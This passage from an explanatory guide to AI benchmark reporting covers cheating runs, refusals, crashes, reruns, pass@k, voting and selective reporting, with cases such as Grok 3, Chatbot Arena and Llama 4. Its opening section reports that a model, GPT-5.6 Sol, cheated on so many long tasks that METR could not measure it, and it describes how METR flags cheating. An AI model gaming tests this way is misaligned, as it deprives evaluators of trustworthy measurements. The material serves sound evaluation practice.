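Discarding the attempts destroyed the most useful evidence, although it looks like a compromise between the other two treatments. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, because every attempt at those tasks had been a cheating attempt. The long tasks show where a strong model starts to fail. Without them, METR has to extrapolate the curve to 50% from shorter tasks that the model usually passes.

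For example, suppose the longest remaining tasks take four hours, and the model passes 95% of the one-hour tasks and 85% of the four-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 29 hours. If the model had passed 90% of the four-hour tasks instead, the curve would cross 50% at about 236 hours. A five-point increase in one pass rate, which chance could easily produce, makes the horizon eight times longer.

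METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours, which rules out the 71-hour and 270-hour figures. The 11.3-hour figure falls below that limit, but its interval extends far beyond it, and the estimate depends on how well METR detects cheating. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Missed cheating still counts as success and makes the estimate too high, but the estimate could also be too low, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

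The researchers therefore relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. This evidence led them to believe that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and they concluded that it could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported all three treatments but used the 11.3-hour figure, which counts cheating as failure, to place the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. This was sensible because METR normally scores every model that way. A developer that discarded its own model's cheating runs and compared the resulting 71 hours with a rival's standard figure would mislead readers, even if a footnote disclosed the exclusion.

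Counting cheating as failure is usually the best main rule. Evaluators can set it in advance, it gives a model no credit for exploiting the test, and it keeps the difficult tasks in the count. But it records a failure when no one knows whether the model could have done the task without cheating, which is one more reason to report the score both ways. If the scores differ as much as METR's did, the evaluators should say, as METR did, that the test failed to measure the model.

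### Refusals

Any score meant to describe a product should count a refusal as a failure, because a customer whose coding assistant refuses a task gets no code. Leaving refusals out can inflate the score of a model that refuses difficult tasks. Suppose one model refuses 100 of 500 tasks and passes 300 of the rest, while another attempts all 500 and passes 350. Without the refusals, the first scores 75% and the second 70%, although the second completed 50 more tasks.

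Excluding refusals is easier to justify when the evaluator wants to measure what the underlying model can do, apart from its safety filters. The report should then state that aim and also give the score with refusals included, as Vals AI did for Claude Fable 5.1.

Developers need to decide what counts as a refusal before grading. Models often add warnings to an answer or complete only part of a task. A developer who sorts these cases after seeing the grades can call the failed ones refusals and keep the successful ones as passes. Readers should be suspicious if a report excludes refusals without counting them, or excludes them only for the developer's own model.

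### Crashes and tasks that will not run

Whether to exclude a crash depends on what caused it. A power cut has nothing to do with the model, but if a program runs out of memory, that may be because the model wrote wasteful code, in which case the crash is part of its performance. A fair rule excludes only crashes with an outside cause and has someone who can't see the grade decide which those are. An unfair rule usually shows in the numbers, for example if a developer reports many more crashes for its own model than for others on the same machines, or if the crashes are concentrated in the hardest tasks. Many evaluators rerun crashed tasks instead, which has its own problems.

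Some tasks never run properly on a particular company's machines. OpenAI left 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks out of its GPT-4.1 results for this reason. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explains the omission and gives both scores, 54.6% on the remaining 477 tasks and 52.1% if the 23 count as failures.

OpenAI gave only one score for GPT-5. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and notes that this omits 23 of the 500 tasks. Readers can calculate that the model passed about 357 of the other 477, so its score on all 500 would be 71.5% if it failed the omitted tasks and 76.1% if it passed them. The main announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), mentions the fixed set of 477 beside the coding results, but its summary gives "74.9% on SWE-bench Verified" without that qualification.

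The evidence suggests that OpenAI chose fairly which tasks to exclude. It named all 23, and the list for GPT-5 is identical to the one for GPT-4.1, so nobody picked them to suit the newer model. The stated reason concerns the company's infrastructure, not the model's answers. But the excluded tasks can be run elsewhere. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 tasks that work on its own machines. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Scores under the same benchmark name thus came from four different sets of tasks.

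The omission is acceptable under the six questions in the previous section if it is disclosed. OpenAI disclosed it better for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5, because readers could see without doing any arithmetic that the choice could make a difference of 2.5 points.

### A count at every stage

Clinical trial reports normally include a flow diagram, which is a good format for reporting exclusions. It shows how many patients the researchers considered, assigned to each treatment, and included in the final analysis, as well as how many dropped out and why. Patients often leave a trial because the drug isn't helping or makes them ill, so counting only those who stayed can make a drug look better than it is. Excluding runs that crashed or involved cheating can inflate an AI model's score in the same way.

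Evaluators could publish a similar count for test items. Here is one for the 500-task example, if reviewers checked both passes and failures for faulty items and none of the faulty items had crashed or been flagged for cheating:

| Stage | Items affected | Items in the count | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, all items attempted | – | 500 | 300 | 60.0% |
| Remove faulty items | 25 failures, 10 passes | 465 | 290 | 62.4% |
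| Count cheating as failure | 10 passes | 465 | 280 | 60.2% |
| Count crashes as failure | 20 crashes | 465 | 280 | 60.2% |

The last row shows that there were 20 crashes, but it doesn't change the score because the raw score already counted them as failures. The final score is almost the same as the raw score. A developer who stopped after the second row would have reported 62.4%, even though each step up to that point was justified.

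For SWE-bench Verified, the count would start with the 1,699 tasks that experts reviewed, then give the 500 they kept and the 477 that OpenAI ran. A separate line for the audit would state that engineers examined 138 tasks, found 82 of them faulty, and did not examine the other 362. A count would also have improved METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the three estimates but not how many attempts METR flagged or how many long tasks lost all their data.

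Each model in a comparison needs its own count of excluded runs, since two models rarely lose the same ones. Readers can then recompute the scores, counting the first-place model's excluded runs as failures and the second-place model's as passes. If the order stays the same, the exclusions did not decide the ranking. If it changes, the developer should justify its exclusions before claiming the lead.

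## Repeating and rerunning a test

The developer in the example could rerun the 20 crashed tasks instead of leaving them out of the count. Evaluators repeat tests to find out how much a score varies, to replace runs that broke, or to give the model another try at tasks it failed. A report could call any of these "multiple runs", but they affect the score very differently.

### How much scores vary

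Most papers on AI agents report a single run per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, tested whether one run is enough by collecting 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next word. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be just noise. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Leech and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst of ten runs can reach 10%.

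Averaging several full runs reduces this noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the average of five runs has a standard deviation of 1.5/√5, or about 0.7 points. But for a score of 60% on 500 tasks, five runs would reduce the total standard error only from 2.2 to about 1.7 points, because repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

A developer who repeats the whole benchmark should publish the average, the number of runs and the spread. Publishing the highest of the five scores would add about 1.7 points on average. Leech and colleagues cite an extreme case from image recognition, in which training with 10,000 random seeds and keeping the best produced a spurious gain of 1.82%.

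Repeating a test on the same machines doesn't show how much the machines affect the score. Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise, described earlier, began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had enforced these amounts as hard limits, so a task that briefly needed more memory crashed, while the leaderboard's machines allowed brief overruns. Allowing three times the recommended resources removed nearly two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without changing the score by more than chance could explain.

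Limits can also favor one model over another. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing a large collection of data science software and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. With more memory, both approaches can work.

More memory helped less on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench, where removing the limits had added 6 points. Anthropic's engineers ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. They also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but they didn't measure the effect. They recommend running public coding tests at several times of day and on several days. They advise readers to be skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the developers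 have documented and matched their test setups.

Evaluators also limit how much computing an agent may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* that raising these limits changes both the models' measured ability and how fast AI appears to be progressing. A second run with a higher limit is therefore a different test, and averaging the two scores would not give the agent's score at either limit.

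### Rerunning crashed tasks

Suppose the developer reruns the 20 crashed tasks, and the model passes them as often as it passed the other 480. That rate is 300/480, or 62.5%, so the developer should expect 12.5 more passes:

$$\frac{300 + 0.625 \times 20}{500} = 62.5\%$$

Dropping the crashes gives the same number, but it relies on an assumption about how the model would have done on those tasks, which the rerun measures. The score is 61.6% if the model passes 8 of the 20 tasks and 63.2% if it passes 16.

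The true score may well be below 62.5%, because most of the tasks that crashed in Anthropic's study would have failed anyway. If the same is true here, and the model passes only five of the 20 crashed tasks, its score is 61.0%.

A fair rerun rule defines a crash by what the software did, not by the grade. It keeps the model, harness and limits the same, sets a maximum number of retries, and specifies what happens if the task crashes every time. Once a rerun finishes, its result is final. If the developer decides the tasks need more memory, it should rerun all 500 with the higher limit.

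Timeouts are harder to classify because they can be caused by a slow server or by a model repeating the same steps without progress. A developer who looks for server trouble only among the failed runs will give only failed tasks a second chance. If the server was slow for an hour, the fair remedy is to rerun every task from that hour, including those the model passed.

A report can disclose reruns briefly by saying, "Twenty runs crashed before the model gave an answer. We reran each one once under the same conditions, and 12 passed. Without the reruns, the score would be 60.0% instead of 62.4%."

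### Eleven completed runs out of twelve

A single crash matters more in a test with only a few runs. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to test whether a model can break into a well-defended system without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that both models succeeded "in every completed run". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

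AISI could have reported GPT-6 Astra's result in several ways. The intervals below assume that the runs were independent:

| Way of reporting | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 11 completed runs | 100% | 71.5% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 runs started | 91.7% | 61.5% to 99.8% |
| 12 of 12, if a rerun had succeeded | 100% | 73.5% to 100% |
| 11 of 12, if a rerun had failed | 91.7% | 61.5% to 99.8% |

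"11 of 11" best describes what GPT-6 Astra can do, provided that the report also mentions the twelfth run, which was interrupted by a fault in the test equipment. "11 of 12" counts that fault as a failure by the model. Beside GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12, it would also suggest that the newer model is more reliable, and the interrupted run is no evidence of that. But "11 of 12" is useful as a worst case, and here even that result leaves no doubt that GPT-6 Astra can do the task.

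Leaving out interrupted runs can bias the results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A longer run is more likely to be interrupted by a fault, and a run in which the model is struggling probably lasts longer. Dropping interrupted runs could therefore remove more failures than successes. This is a minor worry here because all 11 completed runs succeeded, but it would matter if only six had.

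A rerun would have been better than either count if AISI could have kept the conditions the same. Those conditions included another fault, a configuration error that helped the models by giving them more access to the network at the start than AISI had intended. If AISI had corrected the error before rerunning the twelfth attempt, that attempt would have been a harder test than the other 11. AISI disclosed the error, and Thesis9 reports that the next version will test two starting points separately. Evaluators should look for faults that help a model as carefully as they look for faults that prevent it from succeeding.

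Repeated runs also show how typical a result is. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost $168.

### Rerunning failed tasks

Now suppose that the developer leaves the 20 crashes as failures and reruns the 180 tasks that the model actually failed. If the model has a 15% chance of passing each one on a second try, it will pass about 27 of them:

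$$\frac{300 + 0.15 \times 180}{500} = \frac{327}{500} = 65.4\%$$

The model has not improved. It failed some of those tasks through bad luck, but it also passed some of the 300 through good luck, and the developer never retests the passes. If the developer reran both groups, about 27 passes would turn into failures, because two runs of the same model under the same conditions should on average have as many changes in one direction as in the other. The expected score of a second full run would still be 60.0%.

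Further reruns inflate the score further. If the chance of passing stays at 15%, a second round on the remaining failures brings the score to 70.0% and a third to 73.9%. Every pass is real, so a reader could detect the reruns only from the logs of the failed attempts.

The 65.4% correctly measures how often the model succeeds at least once in two tries. Tasks it passed the first time already meet that condition, so the developer doesn't need to rerun them. The number is acceptable if the report describes it this way and gives the single-attempt score beside it. Publishing it as an ordinary score misrepresents the test, and doing so knowingly is falsification.

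Retrying failures can be worthwhile when evaluators want to know whether a model can do something at all. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and according to Thesis9, AISI noted that more time or different prompts might have changed the result. A success under those conditions would matter for judging risk, but it would not be a fair reason to move the model up a ranking in which the others had less time.

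### Stopping when the score looks good

A developer can get the same kind of inflated score without rerunning any particular task. Suppose each full run of a benchmark is equally likely to give 58% or 62%, so the true average is 60%. The developer stops if the first run gives 62%. Otherwise, it runs the benchmark once more and publishes the average of both runs. There are three possible results:

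| First run | Second run | Published score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | None | 62% | 1/2 |
| 58% | 62% | 60% | 1/4 |
| 58% | 58% | 58% | 1/4 |

The expected published score is 60.5%, half a point too high, even though the developer includes every run it made. The bias arises because the developer averages in a second run only when the first goes badly. This bias is harder to notice than picking the best run, because the developer can truthfully say that it discarded nothing.

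The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance, but that can waste a lot of computing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program called optstop that stops testing once the estimate reaches a precision the evaluator chose before the test, whether the score is high or low. It also stops if more runs no longer narrow the range of plausible scores, and it records why it stopped. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, optstop saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. AISI notes that the savings would be smaller for a test with fewer planned runs.

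Stopping a test early works only if the tasks come in random order. If the easy ones come first, the score will be too high. When successes are rare, a long series of failures can also look like a precise result. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### Scores built from several attempts

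Some scores combine several attempts on purpose. The most common is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 20% chance of being correct on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%.

In practice nobody knows the 20%, so evaluators make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

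The bottom of the fraction, also written C(n, k), is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The top is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random group of k attempts contains no correct one. With two correct attempts out of ten and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252, so pass@5 is 77.8%. This is higher than 67.2% because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's real chance of success. If that chance is 20%, the model will sometimes get none of the ten right and sometimes four. Over many such tests, the formula averages 67.2%. For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate pass@k for each task and average the results.

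Pass@k gives the model credit if any of its k answers is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Majority voting avoids this by having the model answer the same question many times and grading only the most common answer. Evaluators often label the result cons@k, for "consensus".

Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. A vote over five attempts is right 68.3% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the vote is right just 31.7% of the time. Models often do better than this because their wrong answers differ, so a correct answer can win with well under half the votes. The method needs short answers that software can compare, such as the number that solves a mathematics problem. It is harder to apply to computer programs, because two working programs rarely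 match line for line.

A developer can also have a scoring model rate the attempts and submit only the one it rates highest. The submitted answer can be correct only if at least one attempt is, so pass@k is the upper limit on the score. In the example with a 20% chance per attempt, at least one of five attempts is correct 67.2% of the time. If the scoring model picks a correct one in 70% of those cases, the final score is 47.1%. The scoring model must not have access to the benchmark's answers or hidden tests, because the developer would then in effect be reporting pass@k.

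Each of these scores can describe how people actually use a model, but the label has to say what happened:

| Score | When it describes real use | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | The user takes the first answer | "60.0%, average of five runs" |
| pass@k | The user can easily recognize a correct answer, for example by running tests | "67.2% with at least one of five attempts correct; 20% on a single attempt" |
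| Majority vote | The product itself asks the model many times and returns the most common answer | "Most common of 64 answers" |
| Choice by a scoring model | The product includes the same scoring model and makes as many attempts | "Best of five, chosen by a scoring model that cannot see the answers" |

### The dispute over Grok 3

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) presented it as the company's most advanced model, with significant improvements in reasoning and mathematics. An accompanying chart compared scores on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. The newsletter Data Phoenix gives the numbers behind the argument that followed. OpenAI's o3-mini-high is its o3-mini model set to reason at length:

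| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in xAI's chart |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared its own models' 64-attempt scores with a single-attempt score for o3-mini-high. On single attempts, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high. Techedt (2025) adds that Grok 3 also scored slightly below OpenAI's older o1 at a medium setting, although xAI was marketing Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI".

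Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the criticism "Completely Wrong". According to the news site LatestLY, he wrote, "We just used the same method you guys used", and posted a chart for the previous year's competition. OpenAI had published charts with scores from several attempts, but Techedt notes that these mainly compared OpenAI's models with each other.

xAI used voting only for the Grok models in its chart instead of treating all the models alike, which weakens Babuschkin's defense. Leech and colleagues report an earlier case, in which Google's Gemini launch compared Gemini's majority vote over 32 attempts at school mathematics problems with a GPT-4 Turbo score that did not use voting.

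The table also shows that voting can change a ranking. Grok 3 mini beats Grok 3 on single attempts but loses to it with 64, so nobody can estimate o3-mini-high's missing score by adding a fixed bonus to its 86.6%. According to the blog Kowatek, an outside commentator later charted 64-attempt scores for nearly every model and thought Grok looked good. OpenAI's single-attempt lead was not decisive, because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions and o3-mini-high led Grok 3 mini by less than two.

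xAI did publish its single-attempt scores in the same announcement, so this was not falsification. But the comparison invited readers to conclude that Grok 3 had beaten o3-mini-high under equal conditions, and the evidence didn't support that. It was misleading despite disclosure. xAI could have fixed it by showing only single-attempt scores for all three models.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the companies had also left out the cost of reaching each score. Sixty-four attempts require roughly 64 times as much computing as one, and few customers would pay for that to answer an ordinary question.

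Developers have since begun to sell this extra effort as a product. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported 38.6% on Humanity's Last Exam for the ordinary model with tools and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Customers can buy Heavy, so its score reflects real use, as long as nobody presents it as the ordinary model's.

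Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 also included results for agents working in parallel, including the BrowseComp scores discussed earlier, where a team of agents beat a single agent by 2.8 points. Agents in a team can divide up a question, so the team's score is neither a vote nor a pass@k, but readers still need to know about the extra computing. Anthropic labeled the two setups separately, so a buyer can decide whether the gain is worth the cost of a team.

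Some launch announcements now also give the time taken. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page, reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times come from simulations, but they show that the newer model did not score higher just by taking longer.

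## Choosing which models, benchmarks and examples to show

Near the end of development, a company usually has several variants of a new model and has to decide which to release. Choosing the one with the highest score is sensible, but that score will tend to be too high, just as the best score from several runs of one model is.

### Why the best score overstates quality

Suppose the developer in the 500-task example has ten variants, each of which would pass 60% of such tasks in the long run. The developer tests each variant on a different set of 500 tasks, so the errors are independent, and each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. A single variant has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 2.2 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is more than 80%. The best of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, above the true rate, so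 a developer who publishes only that score should expect to report about 63.4% for a 60% model.

Developers normally give every variant the same tasks, which shrinks the effect. If the 500 tasks happen to be unusually hard, all the variants score too low together, and none gains on the others. Only luck that differs between variants can decide the winner. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two variants' scores, the expected excess is

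$$\text{excess} = e_N \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $e_N$ is the average height of the best of $N$ independent scores, in standard errors:

| Variants | $e_N$ | Excess with independent errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |

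The correlation depends on the benchmark. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured it for five versions of Qwen2.5, a small open model. It was 0.94 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the 500-task example, the best of ten variants would look 0.8 points too good at the MMLU correlation and 2.6 points too good at the GSM8K correlation.

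Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Suppose ten variants have true scores that average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. On average, the winner will score about 64.6%, but its true score will be about 62.1%. Customers therefore benefit from only 2.1 points of its 4.6-point lead over the average variant, and the other 2.5 points are luck.

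### Testing the winner again

Testing the winning variant on 500 new tasks separates the two. The variant won partly because chance raised its score on the first 500 tasks. The new tasks played no part in choosing it, so chance is as likely to lower its score on them as to raise it, and the second score is right on average. Repeating the test on the same 500 tasks wouldn't be enough, because a variant that happened to suit those tasks would still suit them. The developer also has to publish the second score whatever it is, because rejecting a disappointing result and moving on to the runner-up would be another round of selection.

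For the 500-task example, a good disclosure could be as short as this: "We tested ten variants and chose the one with the highest score, 63.4%. On 500 new tasks, it scored 60.4%."

Leaderboards produce the same bias even when every company submits only one model, because the top place tends to go to a model that is both good and lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half, and rescored the winner on the other. Across 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's first score was too high by an average of 2.38 points.

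They also estimated the bias on complete leaderboards. They drew many random samples of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where two entries shared the lead with 79.2%, the estimated excess was 0.90 points. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.90 points. On a LiveBench section with only 50 tasks, the excess was 3.86 points. Halving the bias requires about four times as many tasks.

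This correction can't account for variants a company tested privately, because outsiders don't know how many there were. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. The answer depends on how correlated the variants are assumed to be. In their scenarios, 27 related variants call for as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. But hidden selection often isn't the main problem. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbors they checked on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant even if its developer had tested nothing else.

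### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

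$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

This accounts for the strength of each opponent, which a simple count of wins would not. The site converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies were testing many variants under anonymous names and could withdraw any they didn't want to publish. It counted 27 such variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. To find out who had made an anonymous model, the researchers asked the model itself several times, and they acknowledge that this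 method could have misattributed some.

The paper's estimates of the benefit vary widely. One simulation set the average score of a family of variants at 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20, so at least one must be wrong. In another simulation, a company with slightly weaker models overtook a stronger competitor by testing several variants while the competitor submitted only one.

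The researchers, many of them from the AI company Cohere, then tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

The gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. Each score had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if the margins are 95% confidence intervals. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, and publishing only the higher score would raise the reported result by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions probably reflects a real difference as well as luck.

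### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena disputed much of this, though not the count of 27, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could use it, and that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

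The estimate of 11 points is plausible. A model that wins half its contests has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, and the highest score among 50 equally good models should be about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. Among 27 such models, it should be about 13 points too high.

The much larger gains in the simulation must therefore come mostly from differences between the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique apparently by LMArena's team, objects that the researchers chose the size of those differences. It also argues that a benchmark is meant to help a company find its best model. This second argument is a good answer to the charge of inflated scores, provided that the company releases the model it chose and that a better Arena score means a better model.

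The second condition is doubtful. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without any beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won on 49.9%. The second version's MMLU score was slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the real site. Still, the result suggests a company can make a model more appealing to Arena voters without making it more knowledgeable.

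Chatbot Arena's operators first defended their policy by saying they published scores only for models that companies had released. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this didn't address the complaint, because a company could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. He asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores.

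Singh and colleagues similarly demanded that the site publish every variant's score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. The operators have adopted neither proposal, but they have changed how they label scores. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that May, if more than ten models had been privately tested in parallel, the released model's score was "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), drops the threshold of ten, so any score based on anonymous testing is now preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release.

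Collecting new votes is the right way to correct a score inflated by luck, but the policy doesn't say whether Arena discards the old votes. If it combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the inflation remains. For the best of 27 equally good variants, that would be about 8 points instead of 13. Readers also still can't see how many variants a company tested, which they would need to know to judge the remaining inflation.

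### Llama 4

Meta's private tests came just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of the models, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because Maverick seemed worse to them than lower-ranked models, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality", not the one users had downloaded.

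Meta had disclosed this, though not prominently. Its announcement attributed the Arena score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, and small print elsewhere mentioned the optimization. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests for public review and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site, where it ranked about 32nd.

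Meanwhile, people claimed online that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and blamed the models' uneven quality on early problems in how other companies were running them. His denial did not address whether Meta had chosen different versions for different tests.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same accusation. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened, but he had also said that he had hardly been involved in Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta's leadership. *The Benchmark Trap*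 (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far in calling this "admitted manipulation", since LeCun was describing other people's work.

Even without LeCun's account, the Arena score does badly on the six questions. Readers assume that results under one model name come from one model, just as Obokata's readers assumed that all the lanes came from one gel. With the phrase "experimental chat version", Meta disclosed that the version was different, but not that readers couldn't use it or how much it changed the ranking, which turned out to be about 30 places. Meta has not published the other variants' scores or said when it decided which version to submit. It is also hard to argue that the treatment was equal if Meta tuned one version for Arena's voters and released another. The substitution was easy to undo only because the released model was downloadable and Arena could test it.

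The score was therefore misleading despite the disclosure. Calling it falsified would require evidence of what the people responsible knew. LeCun's remark is a reason to look for that evidence, but it is secondhand. Meta could have avoided the problem by releasing the chat version under its own name or by showing both scores.

### Choosing benchmarks

A developer can also test one model on many benchmarks and publish only the favorable results. Suppose it compares its model with an equally good one on 12 benchmarks of 500 tasks each, and each difference in score has a standard error of 3.1 points, as calculated earlier for two separate sets of tasks. Each model will lead on about six benchmarks by chance. If the developer shows only the benchmarks where its model leads, readers will see about six wins, no losses and an average lead of 2.5 points, even though every score shown is correct.

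The choice of benchmarks can favor a company whose models are better at some kinds of task than others. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predicted models' scores from their general ability. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A table with three coding benchmarks and no image benchmarks would therefore favor Anthropic even if the scores had no random error.

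No list of benchmarks is neutral, and a developer can be right to leave out a benchmark that is broken, contaminated or so easy that every model scores close to 100%. A fair developer settles the list before seeing the new model's results and explains any change from the previous release. Readers can check part of this by comparing the two releases' announcements and, if a benchmark has disappeared, looking for a stated reason and an outside tester's result. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, for example, it published its audit of the faulty tasks. Readers have good grounds for suspicion if a developer drops a benchmark without giving a reason and the new model is later found to score worse on it than the old one.

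The easiest fix for selective reporting is to publish every result, with the favored ones in the main table and the rest in an appendix. Some readers will see only the main table, so it should include at least one benchmark on which the model does poorly, if there is one. Weak comparison models can also make a table misleading.

### A test for strategic reporting

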